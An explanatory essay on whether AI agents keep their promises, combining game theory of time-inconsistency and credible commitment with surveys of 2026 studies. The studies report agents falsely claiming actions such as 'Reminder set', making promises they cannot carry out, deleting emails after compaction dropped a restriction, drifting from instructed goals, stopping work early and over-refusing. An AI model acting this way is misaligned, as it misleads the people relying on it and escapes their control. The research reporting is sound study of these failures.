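# Will Another AI Agent Keep Its Promise? Time-Inconsistency and the Verification of Commitments

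## Why a promise can fail when it falls due

A promise is a statement by one party, the promiser, that it will do something later. Promises matter most when another party, the relying party, has to act before it can know whether the promiser will follow through, as when a customer pays a deposit or a firm turns away its other suppliers. Economists and game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have worked on this problem since the 1950s, mostly with people, firms and governments in mind. It now also arises between AI agents, software systems that negotiate, buy, sell and carry out tasks for a principal, the person or organisation they act for.

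Some promisers lie from the start. A harder case is the promiser that is sincere but finds on the due date that it would do better by breaking the promise. This is an example of time-inconsistency, in which the plan that is best for an agent when it makes the plan is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. This can happen even to a careful, far-sighted agent, and a relying party that sees it coming will often refuse to deal at all. The relying party needs a commitment, which is a promise together with whatever makes the promiser likely to keep it.

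### A trade with payment in advance

Suppose a buyer's agent needs a cleaned and labelled dataset that is worth 100 to it. A seller's agent offers to produce the dataset for 60, payable in advance. Producing it will cost the seller 40. Each agent counts its principal's gains and losses as its own, and three outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer pays and the seller delivers | 40 | 20 |
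| The buyer pays and the seller keeps the money without delivering | −60 | 60 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

Both agents prefer an honest trade to no deal. Game theorists predict whether they will get one using backward induction, which means working out the last choice first. Here the seller chooses last, when it already has the money. Delivering leaves it with 20 and not delivering leaves it with 60. The difference of 40 is the temptation, which is what the promiser gains by breaking the promise instead of keeping it, measured when the promise falls due. The temptation equals the cost of the work because the seller keeps the payment either way, so it would be 40 whether the price was 45 or 95.

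A buyer that expects the seller to be purely self-interested compares a payoff of −60 from trading with 0 from declining, so it declines. Both end up with nothing, although the trade would have created 60 of value between them. The seller is therefore worse off because it is free to cheat.

Game theorists call this result subgame perfect. A subgame is whatever remains of the game from some point onward. A set of plans, one per player, is subgame perfect when no player could do better by changing its own plan in any subgame, including those that play never reaches. The plan "deliver if paid" fails that test in the subgame that begins once the buyer has paid.

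Reversing the order of the trade does not help much. If the seller works first and the buyer pays afterwards, the buyer already has work worth 100 and can save 60 by not paying, which is a stronger temptation than the seller had.

A real buyer will seldom be certain that the seller is purely self-interested. Let p be the probability that the seller delivers. Paying then brings the buyer 40 with probability p and −60 with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worthwhile when

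40p − 60(1 − p) > 0, that is, 100p > 60, or p > 0.6.

0.6 is the buyer's reliance threshold, the lowest probability of delivery at which relying on the promise is worthwhile. It equals the price divided by the value of the work, so a price of 45 would lower it to 0.45 but leave the temptation at 40. A better alternative raises the threshold, so a buyer with another offer worth 10 needs p above 0.7. The calculation also assumes that the principal can easily absorb a loss of 60. A principal that would be ruined by such a loss should require a probability above 0.6.

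### Why the best plan changes

Economists have described two forms of time-inconsistency, and they call for different remedies.

The older account, from Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), concerns a single person who makes a spending plan and is free to reconsider it. Strotz asked whether the person will stick to the plan even if everything turns out as expected. He concluded that they generally will not, because of how people discount the future, or give less weight to satisfactions that are further off. If that weight depends on how far a satisfaction is from today, it changes as the date approaches.

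Suppose a person gives this year a weight of 1, next year a weight of 1/2 and the year after a weight of 1/3. In 1956, the year 1957 counts one and a half times as much as 1958. When 1957 arrives, it has a weight of 1 and 1958 has a weight of 1/2, so 1957 now counts twice as much, and the person spends more of the money than the plan allowed. If the weights had been 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the ratio would have been two to one in both years and the person would have kept to the plan. Strotz proved that discounting at a constant rate, where the weight on a moment t years away is kᵗ for some constant k, is the only pattern that lets the plan hold at every later date. Present bias, the human habit of overweighting whatever is immediate, breaks that condition.

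In this form, the agent's preferences change only in the sense that the same discount function is now applied from a later date. Someone who understands this about themselves has two strategies. One is precommitment, which means closing off future options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments a year instead of nine, although taking it in nine would have earned him interest. The other strategy, which he called consistent planning, is to drop any plan one will not follow and choose the best of those that remain, which is backward induction against one's later self. Strotz thought precommitment was not more common because people are unsure what they will want and what opportunities will arise, and will give something up to keep their options open.

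The seller in the trade has no such quirk. It ranks 60 above 20 and 20 above 0 before, during and after the deal. Its situation has changed by the due date, because the buyer has already paid.

Kydland and Prescott (1977) found this form of the problem in economic policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, one of two joint articles behind their economics Nobel Prize (2004). One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, so its best plan at first is to announce that it won't protect any houses. Once houses exist, its best plan is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so unless a law forbids building, they build, and the army engineers follow with the levees.

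The general argument needs just two periods. Write π₁ and π₂ for the government's policies in the two periods, x₁ and x₂ for what the public does, and S for the social objective that the government is trying to raise. The public's first decision depends on the policy it expects later, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), and its second is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). When the second period comes, x₁ is history. The government therefore sets π₂ so that

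∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan made in advance has a further term on the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁].

This term is the effect of the expected later policy on what people do earlier. The two conditions give the same policy only if the term is zero, either because expectations do not influence the earlier behaviour or because that behaviour does not affect S. In the trade, the missing term is the buyer's payment. The buyer pays the 60 because they expect delivery, and by the due date the seller already has it.

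Kydland and Prescott gave most attention to inflation. They assumed that unemployment u depends on surprise:

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*,

where x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expected, λ is a positive constant and u* is the natural rate, the level of unemployment when nobody is surprised. To follow the argument with made-up numbers, let u* be 5 per cent and let each point of surprise inflation take half a point off unemployment. Let society's loss be the unemployment rate plus one-eighth of the square of inflation, so that zero inflation is ideal.

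1. The policymaker announces zero inflation. If the public believes it and the policymaker sticks to it, unemployment is 5 and the loss is 5.
2. Once people have settled wages and prices on that belief, a little inflation looks attractive. The policymaker does best at 2 per cent: unemployment falls to 4, inflation adds 0.5, and the loss is 4.5.
3. The public can work this out too, and so it expects 2 per cent from the beginning.
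4. The policymaker now has no better choice than to deliver the 2 per cent. Zero inflation would come as a surprise in the other direction and push unemployment to 6.
5. Unemployment is therefore back at 5, with inflation of 2 on top, and the loss is 5.5.

The policymaker ranks these outcomes just as the seller ranks its own. Cheating a believer is best (4.5), keeping the promise is next (5), and not being believed is worst (5.5). A policymaker who can choose afresh each time gets the worst outcome, while one bound by a rule to hold inflation at zero gets the middle one.

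The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. The first is that the policymaker has something to gain from a surprise. A policymaker content with unemployment at u* would not be tempted. The second is that the public can predict policy. Kydland and Prescott granted that economists still disputed whether people's forecasts are rational in the strict sense used in their paper, but they argued that the usual method of choosing whatever is best at the moment fails even if policy is only partly predictable. Similarly, the buyer does not have to be sure that the seller will cheat, only to put p below 0.6.

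The inflation story does not depend on bad motives. Conflict between a greedy ruler and the citizens would easily explain disappointing policy, as Stokey (2003) remarked in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, but the 1977 result holds even in a society of identical households with identical tastes. The policymaker is not short-sighted either, since it weighs the whole future effect of each decision. Once an expectation has had its effect, however, the policymaker no longer has a reason to care about it. Anyone assessing an AI agent therefore cannot assume that good intentions and careful forecasting are enough to make its promises reliable.

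Kydland and Prescott pointed out that backward induction only works if there is a last period to start from. If the buyer and the seller expect to keep trading with no known end, it doesn't apply, and repetition can support promises that a single trade cannot.

### What makes a promise credible

If the seller loses its 20 because it is free to cheat, it would be better off without that freedom. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about bargaining generally in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagined a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher achieves little, since the owner knows what the house is worth to him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so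 the owner can only take the offer or leave it. The buyer has improved his position by making one of his own options worse. Schelling also noticed that the owner might offer the third party a small sum to call off the bet.

In the bargaining case, one side gains from losing an option at the other's expense, but a promise can benefit both sides. Textbooks list the right to sue and the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. The second is valuable because, as Schelling wrote, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Nobody would lend money to a company that no court could reach. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise never to inform on him, and both would be better off if the promise could bind, but they may find no way to make it binding.

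In the trade, a penalty for non-delivery works if it is large enough. With a penalty of 30, the seller still keeps 30 by cheating and would earn only 20 by delivering, so it cheats and the buyer stays away. With a penalty of 50, cheating leaves only 10, so the seller delivers, never pays the penalty, and earns 20 where it would otherwise have earned nothing. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, made the same point about commitments in general. If the penalty is smaller than the gain from breaking a promise, it doesn't prevent the breach and only leaves the one who promised worse off.

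A seller's bare promise to deliver is cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. A seller that intends to keep the money will say "I will deliver" just as an honest one will, so the buyer learns very little from the words. Cheap talk can work well when both sides want the same thing, as when two people agree on a place to meet, because neither gains by misleading the other. Schelling contrasted talk with moves, which involve a visible sacrifice or risk, or give up a later choice, and can therefore serve as evidence in a way that speech alone cannot. Bare promises are still not necessarily worthless, because some promisers keep them anyway. Experiments are needed to find out how often AI agents do.

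In Schelling's account, a promise is enforceable only if an authority can punish a breach and someone can tell whether punishment is due. The second condition is often harder to meet. A person who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot check how the voter voted, and may have to pay according to who won the election. The buyer of the dataset has the same problem if it can count the rows but cannot tell whether the labels are right. It would then do well to tie the promise to something it can measure, such as accuracy on a sample it has labelled itself, even though the sample is not what it is paying for.

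According to the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, a promiser can gain credibility by reducing its own freedom of action, changing its future payoffs, or manipulating risk. The penalty of 50 changes payoffs. A seller that hands the finished dataset to a third party before the buyer pays gives up some freedom of action.

Threats can fail for the same reason. Schelling used "threat" for a declaration that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose, and suggested "warning" for cases where one would want to do it anyway. Suppose the buyer announces that if the seller fails to deliver, it will spend 20 on a campaign that costs the seller 50. A seller that believes this will deliver, because cheating would leave it with 10 instead of 20. But once the seller has cheated, the campaign would only take the buyer from −60 to −80, so the buyer would rather not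 run it. As long as the threat works, neither side gains by changing its plan alone, so checking for such gains doesn't reveal the problem. Subgame perfection does, because it also tests whether the buyer would want to carry out the threat after a breach.

Schelling observed that a promiser bears a loss when the promise succeeds, whereas a threatener bears one when the threat fails. If the buyer believes the seller, it pays, and the seller then has to bear the cost of 40. A promiser that offers more than necessary therefore loses the excess every time the promise works, but an oversized threat may add no loss unless it misfires or nobody believes it. The party relying on a promise can release the promiser from it. A threat would be useless if the threatened party could cancel it, so the threatener has to commit itself to someone else or stake its own reputation.

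### When the parties are AI systems

Schelling noted that a negotiator can gain by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change, if the other side can see both the instructions and the fact that they are fixed. Software fits that role only in part, because a principal can write the instructions down and show them to the other side but can usually rewrite them too. Several things that people take for granted about a human promiser also do not hold for an AI agent.

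A principal can run many copies of one agent, so the copy that promised may not be the copy that has to deliver. A principal can also drop an agent with a bad reputation and start again under a new name. Someone can change the agent's instructions or retrain its underlying model between payment and delivery, and its operator may replace it with a newer model that never made the promise. In these cases the promiser may have been sincere and might still have kept its word, but it no longer decides whether to deliver. Strotz called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals", a metaphor for a person that is close to literally true of some software.

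A party relying on an AI agent's promise can sometimes read the agent's program, whereas nobody can read a human's intentions. Reading the program helps only if the same program will make the decision on the due date.

### The order of the checks

The buyer's agent has to decide whether p is above 0.6 and, if it is not, whether it can change the numbers. A sensible first step is to establish exactly what the seller promised and whether it will be able to do it, since a willing seller without the data or computing time will deliver nothing. The buyer's agent then has to judge what the seller will have reason to do once it holds the money, and whether it might keep its word even against its interest, as in the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a stranded hitchhiker who must promise a driver payment on arrival. The record of how agents have behaved after making promises provides some evidence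 for that judgement. If the seller's principal allows it, the buyer can also inspect the seller's program, and must then confirm that this program is the one running.

If p is still too low, the buyer can ask for terms that block a breach or make it unprofitable, such as escrow, a bond or the prospect of further trades. But before either side makes a commitment that nobody can undo, the two should agree on which decisions to leave open, because the commitment will still hold if keeping it becomes harmful.

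## Establish what was promised and whether the agent will be able to keep it

The buyer's agent can split p, the probability that the seller delivers, into two factors: the probability a that the seller's agent will be able to deliver, and the probability w that it will choose to if it can. Then p = a × w, and the reliance threshold of 0.6 becomes

w > 0.6 / a.

If a seller will be able to deliver nine times out of ten, paying it is worthwhile only if it will be willing to deliver at least two times out of three. If a, the probability that the seller will be able to deliver, is below 0.6, paying isn't worthwhile even if the seller is certain to be willing. Ability is usually easier to check than willingness, because much of it depends on how the seller's principal has set up the agent. Before estimating either, the buyer's agent needs to know what would count as delivery.

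### Writing the promise down

A seller that writes "we'll get the labelled data to you next week" has left open how much data it means, how accurate the labels will be and when the week starts. Research on multi-agent systems offers a more exact form, which goes back to Munindar Singh (1999) and to Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti (2004). In the version that Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use in *Empty Commitments*, a commitment has six parts:

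c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩.

The promiser x owes the relying party y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless x is released under ρ. Here is the seller's promise in this form, with some invented details.

| Part | Question | The seller's promise |
|---|---|---|
| x | Who owes? | The seller's principal, acting through its agent |
| y | To whom? | The buyer's principal |
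| φ | Under what condition? | The payment of 60 has reached the seller's account |
| α | What? | Deliver 10,000 cleaned and labelled rows, with at least 95% of labels correct on 500 rows that the buyer has labelled itself |
| δ | By when? | Within seven days of the payment |
| ρ | Who may release the seller? | The buyer's agent, or a person whom the buyer's principal names in writing |

The buyer can now recognise a breach without guessing the seller's intentions. The seller has broken its promise if the payment arrived, seven days have passed, no file matching the description has arrived, and nobody listed in the last row has released the seller. If the payment never arrived, the seller owed nothing.

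The first row names the principal because the principal will still owe the data in seven days, when the agent may no longer exist. The buyer then needs evidence that the principal has authorised its agent to make such promises. In Fornara and Colombetti's account, one agent cannot directly commit another.

Offers, suggestions and statements of ability such as "I can set reminders" can sound like promises, but Tang and colleagues do not count them as promises. A seller's agent that writes "we can deliver within a week" has only said what it can do, so the buyer's agent should ask it to confirm all six parts before paying.

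### Who may release the seller

The buyer can release the seller from the promise, since the seller owes the data to the buyer. Problems arise when someone else tries to do so. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models handle such attempts in a simulated workplace chat. It calls the right to release a promise "standing". The person to whom the agent made the promise has standing, and so does anyone whom that person or the operator's policy authorises, but seniority alone does not confer it.

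In each episode a team member, say Alice, asks a shared assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room once the agenda is final. The assistant agrees in a fixed reply that the researchers wrote. Later someone cancels the request: Alice, a colleague she has named to decide, another colleague, her manager or a bot. They may cancel outright, only hint, or report that Alice has changed her mind. In other episodes nobody cancels, or a colleague revives a request that Alice has withdrawn. The researchers built fifteen such situations and varied the task, the wording, the delay before the condition came true, and whether the operator's policy said who may cancel. This gave 1,440 episodes, and the researchers report results for six models on 1,080 of them.

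An agent can mistakenly drop a promise when told to by someone without the authority to cancel it, or carry out a promise after Alice has released it. Smaller models were prone to the second mistake. Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), still acted in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled outright. It would acknowledge the cancellation, then book the room a few turns later when the agenda became final.

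Larger models seldom did that, but they obeyed almost anyone. Without a stated policy, when a colleague with no authority to cancel the task told the model directly that it was cancelled, Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. When the manager cancelled, the figures were 97% and 100%. Wei and colleagues do not count obeying the manager as an error, because without a policy it is unclear whether a manager may cancel. When a colleague said "go ahead after all" about a task that Alice had cancelled, five of the six models obeyed in at least 67% of runs.

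A one-paragraph policy stating who may cancel a promise helped the larger models a great deal. When someone without the authority to cancel did so or hinted at it, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise without asking Alice in 28% of runs without the policy and 1% with it. The policy barely changed how often Qwen3.5-9B carried out promises it had been released from (67% before, 62% after), but a ledger in which the model recorded each promise and its current status reduced this to 6%. Without the policy, however, the models recorded 42% to 85% of unauthorised cancellations as genuine releases. With both the policy and the ledger, GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of episodes fully correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

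In the dataset trade, a colleague at the seller's firm might cancel the order by writing "don't bother with that order", without the buyer ever hearing about it. The buyer should therefore ask the seller to include ρ in its agent's own instructions and to have the agent keep a status record that it consults before acting. The chat was synthetic and most runs used a single sample, so the exact rates may not carry over to dealings between firms.

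### Promises that nothing can carry out

A chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it may well promise a reminder for tomorrow morning, but it cannot send one. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment: a promise to act after the current turn that nothing in the agent's tools or running environment can carry out. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back. The promise is already empty when the agent makes it, so a relying party that knows the agent's configuration can detect the problem from a single reply.

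Such a promise can fail in three ways. In a capability failure, the agent has no tool for the action, as when the seller's agent cannot reach the raw data or cannot send a file. In a temporal failure, the action is due when the agent is not running and nothing will start it, for instance because the payment arrives overnight. In an agentive failure, somebody else has to act and the agent cannot assign them the job, as when it promises "Our labelling team will start on Monday" but cannot open a ticket for the team.

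An agent that has a suitable tool still has to use it. Tang and colleagues call a feasible promise anchored if the agent calls an enabling tool in the same turn, for example to create a reminder or a ticket, and unanchored if the agent only says it will act. They also count false action claims, such as "Reminder set" when the agent has not set one.

Tang and colleagues tested this with 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks from staff, later deliveries and things to remember for next time. The assistant had one of five set-ups: no tools, basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, or the basic tools plus one of a scheduler, a memory or a ticket system. In half of the runs, the prompt left out whether the assistant would run again or remember anything, which they consider the realistic case. In the other half, the prompt included this information.

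With no tools and nothing stated, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies. Empty commitments accounted for 37.2% of replies and false action claims for 8.7%. Failure rates for individual models ranged from 35.5% to 59.7%. The overall rate was 14.8% with a scheduler, 23.7% with tickets and 28.8% with memory. Models with the scheduler still made no call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, not counting replies that were only waiting for a detail such as the time.

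The 45.9% failure rate partly reflects the choice of requests. Just over half came from handwritten templates, and models failed on 51.7% of those, compared with 26.2% of requests taken from real voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of customer-support requests. The automated checker also tended to flag too many replies. If every reply on which it and the human annotators disagreed counted as acceptable, the overall failure rate would still be at least 31.5%.

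GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies under the same conditions and made no false action claims in 5,860 replies. It also judged every reply in the study, including its own, so the 4.4% deserves more caution. It did well mainly by declining or asking questions. When a scheduler was available, it called it for 34.8% of requests, compared with 54.8% for the small models.

Tang and colleagues then tried three fixes on the small models. The first was to state the facts about the running environment, the second was to add a card of rules that tied every later action to a named tool, and the third was to run their checker on each reply and have the model rewrite any that failed. A fix can also make an agent refuse too much, so they measured how often the models refused requests that their set-up could serve (over-refusal). The changes are in percentage points.

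| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, scheduler available | Over-refusals, scheduler available |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Card of rules | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

With no tools, the assistant could serve none of the requests, so over-refusal did not arise. In the memory set-up, rewriting raised over-refusals by 5.0 points. None of the fixes got the models to use the scheduler for every promise, and rewriting never adds a missing scheduler call because it changes only the wording.

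In the dataset trade, the buyer loses 60 if it accepts an empty promise and forgoes a gain of 40 if it refuses needlessly. Rewriting is clearly worthwhile with those payoffs. The gains and losses from the card of rules roughly cancel out when a scheduler is available.

The buyer's agent should therefore look for a job or ticket that the seller's agent created while making the promise. Tang and colleagues checked only that a call of the right kind existed, so a reminder for the wrong day would have passed. The buyer's agent can also compare the job's trigger, contents and deadline with φ, α and δ.

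### Remembering the terms and acting on them

Even if a promise was feasible on the first day, the agent may have lost track of it by the seventh and fail to keep it. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, the surrounding software usually has the model summarise the history and continue from the summary, a step known as compaction. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work this way, prompts the model for "a handoff summary for another agent that will resume the original task". The agent that delivers the dataset may know of the deal only from such a summary.

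These notes often leave out restrictions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, a message prompted it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had lost the restriction. Across their wider tests, summaries kept an average of only 17% of side conditions. Storing the conditions separately and adding them back after each summary raised that to over 90%.

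Stronger models have the same weakness. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. So the seller's agent will probably remember that it owes a dataset, but it may forget that it must not share the buyer's sample. Such restrictions belong in a store outside the conversation, and the buyer's agent can ask the seller's agent for the full terms late in the job to check whether it still has them.

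An agent that can recite the terms may still fail to act on them. Psychologists call remembering to do something at the right moment without a prompt prospective memory. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting a fact early in a conversation, such as a cello in the boot of a taxi, and later creating a situation in which it mattered. Leading models answered about 98% of direct questions about the fact correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but were much less reliable at raising it themselves. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, raised it in 98% of simple cases in short conversations and 93% at 40,000 tokens, but in only 78% at that length if the user was asking for something else at the same time. It also gave a warning in more than half of the cases where none was needed. Asking the seller whether it remembers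 the agreement is therefore a poor test of whether it will act on it.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) is a closer match to the seller's situation. It tested eight models in a simulated week of 80 steps, in which 81 tasks fell due at certain times or after certain events. The scores penalise both missed tasks and needless actions. The average score was highest, at 65.1%, when the agent could switch on periodic reminders, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with that arrangement. Under every arrangement, models carried out at most half of the tasks set on one day and due on another, although the week contained only seven of these. Models did worst on tasks whose cue they had to look for somewhere other than the clock, such as in an inbox. They caught only 10% of these with optional reminders, and no more than 16.7% under any other arrangement.

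A payment is a cue of this kind if it goes into an account that the seller's agent must remember to check. The buyer should ask whether an incoming payment starts the job automatically.

A separate store of pending intentions also helps. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding one raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on *PM-Bench* from 52% to 76%. The model then completed 70% of tasks on time, up from 43%, but still missed about a quarter. If a were 0.70 for the seller, the buyer would need w above 0.86. The 0.70 is not an estimate for any particular seller, since the model dates from 2025 and ran without extended reasoning. However, newer models also forget. In the chat experiment by Wei and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna with no stated policy failed to carry out 36% of the promises that nobody had cancelled.

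### Drift during a long job

An agent can also move away from its task gradually. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions, and measures it over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents in the study drifted more when the work required them to adapt over a long period and when messages pushed them towards another goal.

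Newer models resist such pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while news and stakeholder messages urged them to cut emissions. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models showed practically no drift.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two forms of drift that call for different checks. In commitment drift, the intention is no longer in what the model is working with. In binding drift, the intention and its object are both still there, but the model no longer connects them. A seller's agent with commitment drift has stopped working on the order, while one with binding drift may be labelling another customer's files instead. Asking for the order number and a few finished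 rows would expose either.

Agents may also stop too soon. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of valid items and used an external program to count them. The agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, completed many of the 50-item tasks but only three out of nine 100-item tasks per condition. The dataset has 10,000 rows, so the buyer should ask for interim batches and count them itself instead of accepting a report that the work is done.

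### Copies, successors and new instructions

The agent that agreed the sale may be one of many copies. If the promise exists only in its conversation, a copy that handles deliveries will have no record of it, and neither will a copy that the operator restores from an older backup. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) points out that matching software does not identify a particular agent, because an operator can install the same files and prompts twice, or restore them after withdrawing their permissions. The paper proposes a separate identity for each installation, but it does not measure how often copies break one another's promises. The buyer's agent can test whether the promise is recorded outside the original conversation by opening a new session with the seller before paying, quoting the order number and asking for the terms. If the new session cannot find the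 order, the promise probably depends on a single conversation.

The seller may also replace the model before the week is out, and it is not settled who would then owe the data. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for institutions to govern economies of AI agents, acknowledges that its design does not define whether an agent with an updated model inherits its predecessor's contracts and reputation. It suggests a lighter re-examination after minor updates. After a major update, the agent would get a new identity, and its open contracts would be explicitly transferred or ended. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) is stricter about long-running tasks. If a model, prompt or tool that governs a task changes partway through, the system rejects work proposed under the old version and runs the task again.

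A buyer can ask which model version the seller is using and whether the provider will retire it within the seven days. It can also require notice of any model change and a new confirmation of the promise from the successor. These steps don't prove which model is actually running, which is a separate problem.

A successor that confirms the terms may still copy its predecessor's mistakes from the transcript. Menon and colleagues had newer models take over a portfolio after GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal for 30 steps. Several continued the drift, even though they had resisted the same pressure on their own. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Some of the others appeared to recognise the right goal but did not fully act on it. A seller that changes models partway through a job should therefore give the new one the written terms as well as the work log,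 and the buyer should inspect the first batch after the change with particular care.

The principal can also change the agent's instructions without changing the model. Menon and colleagues edited the standing instructions after 15 steps, changing the goal from making profit to cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing profit, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched when it had extended reasoning. The experiment tested obedience, and the agents had made no promises. Still, it suggests that the better an agent follows its principal's latest instructions, the more easily the principal can make it break its promises.

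The seller's agent may be unable to warn the buyer, because it cannot know what its principal will tell it next week. The buyer has to find out who can edit the agent's instructions and whether the principal has accepted the promise as its own. If the principal has not, the agent's sincerity on the day of the sale is weak evidence of what it will do after its instructions are edited.

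## Judge whether the agent will still choose to keep it

The buyer's agent now has to estimate w, the probability that the seller will choose to deliver if it can. A seller may back out because the work looks more expensive when it has to start than it did when the deal was made. It may also judge everything correctly and see that it gains more by keeping the money without delivering. These problems need different solutions, so the buyer should find out which one it faces.

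### Present bias

Economists often model present bias with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson made popular in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). An agent values gains and losses u₀ now, u₁ one period from now, and so on, as

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

Here δ is a discount factor applied once for each period of delay, and β is a factor applied just once to everything in the future. If β = 1, the agent discounts at a constant rate and, by Strotz's result, keeps to its plans. If β is below 1, the agent is present-biased.

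To see how this affects a promise, suppose instead that the seller works first and is certain to be paid afterwards. The two sides agree in period 0, the seller bears the cost of 40 in period 1, and the seller receives the 60 in period 2. Let β be 0.6 and δ be 1.

- Value of the plan in period 0: 0.6 × (−40 + 60) = +12
- Value of the same plan in period 1: −40 + 0.6 × 60 = −4

In period 0, the work and the payment both lie in the future, so β discounts them by the same factor and the deal looks good to the seller. In period 1, the work costs the full 40 while the payment still counts for only 36, so the seller doesn't do it. The promise was sincere, and the seller had no chance to take the money without delivering. The buyer keeps its 60 but has no dataset, and it may have turned other sellers away.

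The seller agrees to this deal if δ is above 2/3, but does the work only if βδ is above 2/3. A seller with δ above 2/3 and βδ below 2/3 will promise and then back out.

Small changes to the terms can fix this. If the buyer pays at the moment of delivery, the seller compares 60 with 40 and does the work. A price of 67 would also work, as would a fine of 7 due one period after a breach. A seller that already holds the payment will do the work only if the penalty for breach is above 40, whatever its β.

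A seller that foresees its own bias has reason to ask for the fine, because without it the seller loses a deal it values at 12 in advance. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that researchers who study people have taken demand for commitment devices as evidence that someone is present-biased and knows it. A seller unaware of its bias will accept a fine without asking whether it is large enough. If the fine is 5, skipping the work costs the seller 3 in period-1 terms and doing the work costs it 4, so it skips the work and pays the fine. Among AI agents, a request for a penalty is weaker evidence of present bias, since a perfectly patient seller may also want one to win the buyer's trust.

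An agent trained to maximise rewards discounted at a constant rate has no present bias (β = 1), but a principal can create one with careless instructions. If a seller's agent is told each week to maximise that week's cash, it has no reason to refuse a deal whose costs start next week, but when next week comes it has a strong reason not to carry it out. A language model might also learn impatience from the human writing it was trained on, and several groups have tested for that.

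### What tests of patience have found

Most of these tests give language models the questionnaires that psychologists and economists give people. The results have changed direction over time. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used amounts of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and every model it tested discounted the future more steeply than people do.

A year later, Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, found that models were more patient than people in almost all of the 53 countries they compared. They asked seven models how much money in one year, and how much in ten years, would be as good as $100 now. If the one-year answer is X, then 100 = βδX, so βδ is 100/X. The models' median one-year answers lay between $100 and $110, which puts βδ between 0.91 and 1, while the seller in the example needs only 0.67. Erdem and Ashok also report δ above 1 for four models, which would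 mean valuing money more the later it arrives, but their formula cannot give that result from the median answers they publish.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, also found that the language models they tested were patient. They used the hyperbolic formula that fits many human choices, in which a reward A received after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) now. For people, k was about 0.013, so $100 in a month is worth about $72 today. For the language models, k was below 0.005, so the same $100 is worth at least $87.

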